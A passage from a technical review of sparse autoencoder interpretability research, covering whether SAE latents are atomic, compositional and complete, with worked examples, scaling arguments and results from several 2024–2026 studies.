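The limit of $K$ features is also doubtful. A long paragraph about several people and places plausibly needs more features than a short headline, and researchers don't know the right number for either. The theorem about which atomic features an SAE recovers assumes that every input has exactly $K$ active features, although simulations suggest that this number can vary somewhat. The theory also assumes that every combination of features has an exact description, whereas real SAEs always leave some error.

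The uniqueness theorem also requires that no set of activations has two sparse descriptions. That excludes any dictionary with latents for blue, square and "blue square", because a blue square could be described by the first two latents or by the third alone. Ordinary SAE training doesn't prevent such a dictionary, and the penalty on activations encourages it.

### Small dictionaries and "molecules"

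Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for latents that look composite. They call these latents *molecules*, learned directions that mix several atomic ones, and expect them when a dictionary is too small or its L0 is too low. Suppose every pet is either a dog or a cat. With one latent for all three features, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat". With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

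They found this sequence in SAEs for Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into one vector. With 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048, the latent for "ab" was a mixture of 0.85 "ab" and 0.36 "a", and the general latent fired on only 24% of the words starting with "ab". With 131,072, a general latent fired on 95% of those words.

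Another molecule, from an SAE with 4,096 latents, responds to several things connected with the word "transform". When Peng and colleagues wrote its decoder vector as a mixture of latents from the largest SAE, the parts included data transformations, electrical transformers, geometric transformations, change in general and the *Transformers* films. A question about Autobots activated the molecule and the film latent, but not the latents for change or geometry. This molecule therefore has several meanings, like "too", whereas "pet plus dog" is a child that has absorbed its parent. Neither is a combination in the sense that "blue square" is.

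A question about changing a software subscription activated the latent for change but not the "transform" latent, even though change is part of the "transform" latent's decoder vector. This supports the point that a decoder vector can't show when a latent fires.

Leask and colleagues break the latents of a large SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues break the latents of a small SAE into latents of a large one. Both decompositions are interpretable, so writing one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic. The latents of the largest SAE count as atomic in Peng and colleagues' tables only because they chose that SAE to stand in for the atomic features.

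They do have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on this choice. If the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" all contained the "a" direction, their decoder vectors would overlap. Across 231 pairs of latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents but only 0.008 in the largest SAE. Random directions of the same length overlap about as little, so the shared component had gone. The largest SAE could also use 128 latents at a time instead of 64, so size alone may not be responsible. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at medium sizes, which points to the number of latents used at a time (L0) as the main cause.

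This makes Peng and colleagues' account more convincing for absorbed parents than for combinations. They tested only embedding models, and suggest looking next at the residual stream of a language model.

### Does a yellow shovel keep the shovel?

If SAE latents represent independent parts, adding an adjective to a noun should add latents without removing any. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 series of phrases such as "shovel", "yellow shovel" and so on, up to five adjectives. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …", recorded which latents were active on the noun, and calculated the share of the original latents that had switched off:

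$$R^{(k)} = \frac{\lvert F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k) \rvert}{\lvert F(t_0) \rvert}$$

$F(t_0)$ is the set of latents active for the noun alone, and $F(t_k)$ is the set active after adding $k$ adjectives. If 40 latents fire on "shovel" and 10 of them don't fire on the same word in "yellow shovel", $R^{(1)}$ is 0.25. SAEs that activate a fixed number of latents can't pass this test, because every new latent has to displace an old one.

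On synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs passed a similar test. On real phrases, the active latents changed much more than the meaning did, as judged by human standards. Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents in real models don't combine like items in a bag.

Latents could be lost for several reasons. The SAE might have a "yellow shovel" latent that replaces the separate "yellow" and "shovel" latents, which would be a combination. A latent for yellow tools might have absorbed "shovel". It may also be correct for some latents to switch off. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows "a", so a latent that tracks the previous word should change when an adjective comes between them. Bolik and colleagues check whether each lost latent was active in an earlier layer and whether its input is now near zero or strongly negative, which would suggest that something suppressed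 it.

### Whether effects add up

Replacing "blue square" with "blue" and "square" is safe only if the effects of the two parts on the model add up to the effect of the whole. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of latents add up in general. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed various subsets of them from the activations, and recorded a score for the model's behaviour. They fitted an additive model to these scores, in which each latent contributes a fixed amount. Their measure, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, is the share of the variance in the score that the additive model can't explain.

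The invented cases below show what the numbers mean for two latents, A and B.

| Score with neither, A, B, both | Description | $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | Effects add up exactly | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3 | Each strengthens the other | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Both are needed | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | They cancel out | 1 |

Interactions can be substantial even when $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is low. In the second row, the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, yet $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is only 0.05. For two latents that have an effect only together, it is just 1/3.

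Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, comparing the latents with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions that had the same total. The latents had a lower $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, for example, the median was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the mixtures. This is good evidence that the latents suit the later computation better than arbitrary directions do. It doesn't show that the latents are atomic, because they were compared only with random mixtures and not with much more natural combinations such as "blue square".

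The remaining interactions can matter in practice. In every case, adding a term for each pair of latents improved predictions of which subsets had the largest effects. When Ma and colleagues steered a model on a set of exam questions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.59 with only a separate term for each latent and 0.78 with the pair terms added.

### One concept with several directions

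Adding up features also can't represent how they are related. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the other way round. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which a network could record the difference. The simplest is to transform each item according to its role. If $x$ is the item on top and $y$ the item underneath, the network could store

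$$r = A x + B y$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. As an illustration, let duck be $(1,0,0,0)$ and capybara $(0,1,0,0)$. Let $A$ leave a vector unchanged, and let $B$ move its first two numbers to the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then $(1,0,0,1)$, and a capybara on a duck is $(0,1,1,0)$. The duck has the direction $(1,0,0,0)$ when it is on top and $(0,0,1,0)$ when it is underneath.

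An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn both directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. With two roles, $m$ concepts give $2m$ features, so the list gets longer without adding any new concepts. A meta-SAE wouldn't help, because the two duck directions are at right angles and have no common part. They are related by the matrix $B$, which is the same for every animal, rather than by a vector that one can subtract. Finding one matrix that turned many latents into other latents with the same meaning would be strong evidence for this kind of binding.

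Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting something isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. A probe for toxic text might then rely on the transformed copy, while the model's next word depends mainly on the current token's own toxic direction. Subtracting the probe's direction would then have little effect on the next word.

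With other methods of binding, the number of directions grows much faster. If the network multiplies the features of two items together, $m$ concepts can produce $m^2$ directions, or a million for 1,000 concepts. Many of these would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general, as one might expect if the network multiplies features. Absorption and splitting could produce the same pattern, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their own arguments as conjectural.

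A network may also record relations without using extra directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a small transformer that copies two items in order and represents that order by the relative strength of the items' features. In one SAE trained on it, the activation of a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Two inputs with the same items in opposite orders can therefore activate the same latents at different strengths. A test that records only which latents are active, as the shovel test does, would miss this difference.

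## Judging whether a set of features is complete

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of features could rule out a behaviour such as deliberate deception. It can do so only if the list is complete, because any missing feature could be one involved in that behaviour.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They tested atomicity with meta-SAEs, but completeness does not depend on atomicity. A list made up entirely of atomic features can still be missing half of them. A list of nine coloured shapes covers every object in its small world, even though none of the nine is atomic.

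A complete list of features has an entry for everything that the network represents as a unit and uses in later layers. It doesn't need an entry for every concept that people can name. For example, a dictionary without a latent for New York City can still identify it with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Nobody has an independent record of the units a network uses, so the tests for completeness are indirect. Failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature, because the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data may have been wrong, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It also notes that no general theorem yet shows that the recovered features are a model's unique and complete set.

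### Stitching two dictionaries together

The easiest way to show that a dictionary is incomplete is to find something it lacks. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call *SAE stitching*.

A latent added to a small SAE is a *novel latent* if it lowers the reconstruction error, and a *reconstruction latent* if it raises the error because it covers something the small SAE already represents. For example, if the small SAE has no latent for a feature of strength 1, its squared error is 1 whenever that feature occurs, and adding the right latent lowers the error to 0. If the small SAE already reconstructs the feature perfectly, adding another latent for it doubles the feature's contribution and raises the error from 0 to 1.

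Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. They compared each latent's decoder vector with all those in the smaller SAE and counted the latent as novel if the highest cosine similarity was below 0.7. They chose this threshold by looking at how individual latents changed the error, but a simplified calculation gives almost the same value. Let the activation be the larger SAE's unit vector $u$, and let $v$ be the closest vector in the smaller SAE, with cosine similarity $c$. The smaller SAE reconstructs $c\,v$, which leaves a squared error of $1 - c^2$. Adding $u$ makes the reconstruction $u + c\,v$, with an error of $c^2$. The addition therefore helps if

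$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, the best threshold was only 0.4. One possible reason is that several latents in the smaller SAE jointly reconstruct $u$. Three latents at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.41 to $u$, would together reach the same break-even point.

When the researchers compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents (43%) were novel. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 on other inputs. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

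The researchers also swapped the reconstruction latents for their counterparts, in groups linked by high cosine similarity. This nearly always reduced the number of active latents. A larger dictionary therefore uses some of its extra latents to capture new information and others to represent more sparsely what the smaller dictionary already captured.

Differences between training runs are not enough to explain the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. But the shortcut can mislabel combinations. If a smaller SAE has separate latents for "large", "blue" and "square", a latent for all three at once has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it adds no information.

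Stitching also can't show that the largest dictionary is complete, because there is nothing larger to compare it with. The squared error was still falling at the end of the series, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The error nodes in attribution graphs have a similar limitation, since they measure how much a dictionary misses but don't identify what is missing.

### Rare concepts and curved features

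In 2024, Anthropic studied which concepts get their own latents in dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. When they checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents that fired to have the same chance, and the largest dictionary had only about 12 million.

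*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why frequency matters so much. Suppose each feature is on or off, and feature $i$ is on in a share $p_i$ of inputs. Each time the feature occurs, it adds 1 to the SAE's loss if it has no latent, and only a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features.

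This gets worse if some features are curves or surfaces, such as a circle of the days of the week, instead of single directions. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, but adding more keeps lowering the loss slightly, because each latent then handles a shorter arc and fires less often. If the circular feature occurs often enough, adding another latent for it can lower the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

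Suppose the frequency of the $r$-th most common feature is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha - 1$, the number of features that $N$ latents discover grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary 10,000 times as large finds only 1,000 times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

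Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a network's features. On synthetic shapes whose points varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may not arise.

### A guarantee for common features

Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem concerns exact descriptions, also prove a result about dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. They call it the *recovery principle*. Let $p_r$ be the frequency of the $r$-th most common feature, and let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of all features after the first $m$:

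$$T(m) = \sum_{r>m} p_r$$

A well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents then finds every feature for which

$$p_r \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the total number of features. "Well-trained" means that the dictionary has the right L0 and an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible error. The theorem assumes that every input has the same number of active features and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

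The condition compares two errors. A dictionary with latents for the $m$ most common features has an error of roughly $T(m)$, because it misses the rest. Missing feature $r$ causes an error of roughly $p_r$. If $p_r$ is much larger than $T(m)$, a dictionary without that feature has too large an error to count as well-trained. If $p_r$ is smaller, a dictionary could miss the feature and still count as well-trained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the feature will be found. Most of the proof shows that a mixture of other directions can't replace a missing common feature.

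With a power law of exponent 2, $p_r$ is proportional to $1/r^2$, and $T(m)$ is approximately proportional to $1/m$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{r^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \quad \text{or} \quad r \le \sqrt{\frac{m}{C}}$$

For a dictionary of $m = 131{,}072$ latents, the theorem guarantees only about $\sqrt{m} \approx 360$ features, up to the unknown constant. Guaranteeing ten times as many would take a dictionary 100 times as large. For a general exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number of guaranteed features grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$.

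The guarantee shrinks further as the exponent approaches 1, the usual value for word frequencies (Zipf's law). When the exponent is 1 and there are ten times as many features as latents, the features beyond the first $m$ have a combined frequency about 2.3 times that of the most common feature. In that case, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $C$ is below about 0.4.

### Three tests of the recovery principle

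Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs trained on vectors for 90 million texts. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each direction could match only one direction in another dictionary.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features in a small dictionary persist in larger ones | Match the directions of an SAE with 4,096 latents to those of five larger SAEs | 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in all five |
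| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | Compare SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text | 26% to 59% of directions matched |
| Large dictionaries contain both parents and children | Look for latents matching word prefixes, places and species | Average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level |

The first result is much better than the guarantee. With an exponent of 2, the theorem covers about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096, again up to the constant, but nearly 3,000 directions persisted. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. They suggest the theorem is weak partly because it has to cover every dictionary with a low enough error, including ones training would be unlikely to produce.

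Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones, whereas clusters from k-means, a standard method of grouping similar data, got smaller as their number grew. This result is good evidence that a larger dictionary doesn't just divide every feature more finely.

But persistence doesn't show that a list is complete. The roughly 3,000 persistent directions are only about 2% of the largest SAE's latents, and this test can't establish whether the rest are features. A combination could also persist if it lowers the training loss at every size. Comparing the two models covers more of the largest dictionaries, with about 11,000 of their latents having a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. This is encouraging for two separately trained models, but more than 90% of the latents had no such match.

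The second test used five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia, one without Wikipedia, and the full set. Principal component analysis found the main axes of variation in each collection. At most 15% of these axes matched between any two collections, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't explain the SAEs' overlap. However, some pairs did share data, because the full set was one of the five.

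The third test concerns feature splitting. The latent for words starting with "a" disappeared at medium SAE sizes and returned in the largest SAE, which fits the prediction. But it didn't disappear when all the SAEs had the same L0, so training a larger dictionary won't necessarily recover missing parent features.

In the largest Gemini SAE, 114,762 pairs of latents looked like parents and children, judging by when they fired. One chain led from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

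These tests used only the final vectors of embedding models, so they don't show whether features persist equally well in a residual stream, which also holds intermediate results for later layers.

### Latents that switch off while the feature remains

A list of features is useful for monitoring only if its entries are active when the features are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (its set of directions) from its codes (which latents are active on each input, and how strongly). It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the directions. In practice, the codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is fairly stable.

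Without retraining anything, Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun. The share rose with each adjective and often with depth. The broad pattern was the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun. Where these latents were lost, the encoder's value was close to zero for about 80% of them, rather than strongly negative. So the model had often represented the property earlier, and the latent then faded rather than being pushed down by an opposing direction.

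Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs lost latents in much the same way as other designs. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference between overlapping directions is too small to explain the pattern.

The active latents also matched human categories no better than the original activations did. The overlap between a category's latents and those of its members was essentially unrelated to how typical people consider each member to be. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

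These findings are compatible with the tests by Peng and colleagues, which checked whether directions reappear across dictionaries. A direction for shovels could appear in every dictionary and still fail to fire on a yellow shovel. For someone trying to rule out a dangerous feature, it matters both that the list is complete and that its latents fire reliably, because a latent that fails to fire looks the same as an absent feature. However, the adjective test covers only one kind of change in wording.

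### Near-perfect reconstruction of the wrong features

Synthetic data allows a more direct test, because the researcher knows every feature in advance. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 features into 64 dimensions. The features were all independent in some versions, while in others up to half were children that could occur only with their parents. An SAE counted as successful if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

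None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment succeeded. In each of the ten settings, an average of at most 3.6% of the features had a matching latent. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73 with its closest latent. Yet reconstruction was nearly perfect, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal that the learned features were wrong.

Plascencia checked several explanations. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with the usual small batches of data also failed, although 1,100 of them had only 128 latents, too few to succeed. The share of parent-child pairs had little effect. Increasing the dictionary size from 256 to 512 latents had a larger effect, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

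The failure is probably specific to SAEs that are not sparse enough. An average input contained only four to eight features but activated between 75 and 123 latents. In 64 dimensions, any point that a set of latents can reconstruct can be reconstructed with at most 64 of them, so accurate reconstruction with more than 64 barely constrains their directions. Plascencia penalized total activation and used none of the later designs that directly limit the number of active latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAE the correct L0, it recovered all 50 of their synthetic features.

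The recovery principle covers only dictionaries with the right L0, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but it does show how much that condition matters. On a real network, the right L0 is unknown, and a researcher who relies on reconstruction error alone could have a dictionary like Plascencia's without realizing it. An informative next step would be to repeat the experiment on the same 256 features with SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.

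### Listing later features from earlier ones

A complete list of one layer's features would narrow the search for the next layer's features. If a later feature combines two earlier ones, as a dog head combines a snout with fur, both parts would already be on the list. Researchers also know the weights between the two layers, so they might hope to work out the later features without training another dictionary.

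A list of 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and a list of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion possible pairs. If each neuron in the next layer computed one such combination, a layer of 10,000 neurons could add only 10,000 new features.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that the limit is much looser than that. They consider features that are either 0 or 1, with only a few active at once. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes

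$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Their method instead connects each neuron to a random subset $S$ of the features:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

Each neuron fires if at least two of the features it is connected to are present, but its activation doesn't show which ones. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B recovers the AND of the two.

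For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each is connected to 5% of the 1,000 features. About 25 neurons are connected to both A and B. If only A and B are present, all of these neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are present without B, only the neurons also connected to C output 1. These are about 5% of the 25, so the average is typically around 0.05. The two cases are easy to tell apart, and the same 10,000 neurons also handle nearly all other pairs.

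For $m$ features, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also show how to chain such layers by adding steps that correct the accumulated errors, so that a deep network with layers of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. These results describe what happens as networks become very large, and the ignored factors can be considerable at practical sizes. They don't show that trained language models compute anything this way.

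They also show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains the AND of every pair of features in a form that a linear probe can read, even if nothing later in the network uses it. A successful probe for "A and B" is therefore poor evidence that the combination belongs on the list of features. A list of everything a probe can read would include every pair and many larger combinations, and would tell researchers almost nothing about the network.

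Researchers still have to find out which combinations of features later layers use. The weights alone are an unreliable guide, because overlapping directions create connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these accidental connections a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole instead of one example at a time. Their team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid these connections.

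An attribution graph can show that a combination of features matters on a particular prompt, but someone has to choose a prompt where it occurs. If two independent features each appear in one prompt in 1,000, they appear together in one prompt in a million. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would then have about a 10% chance of including at least one example.
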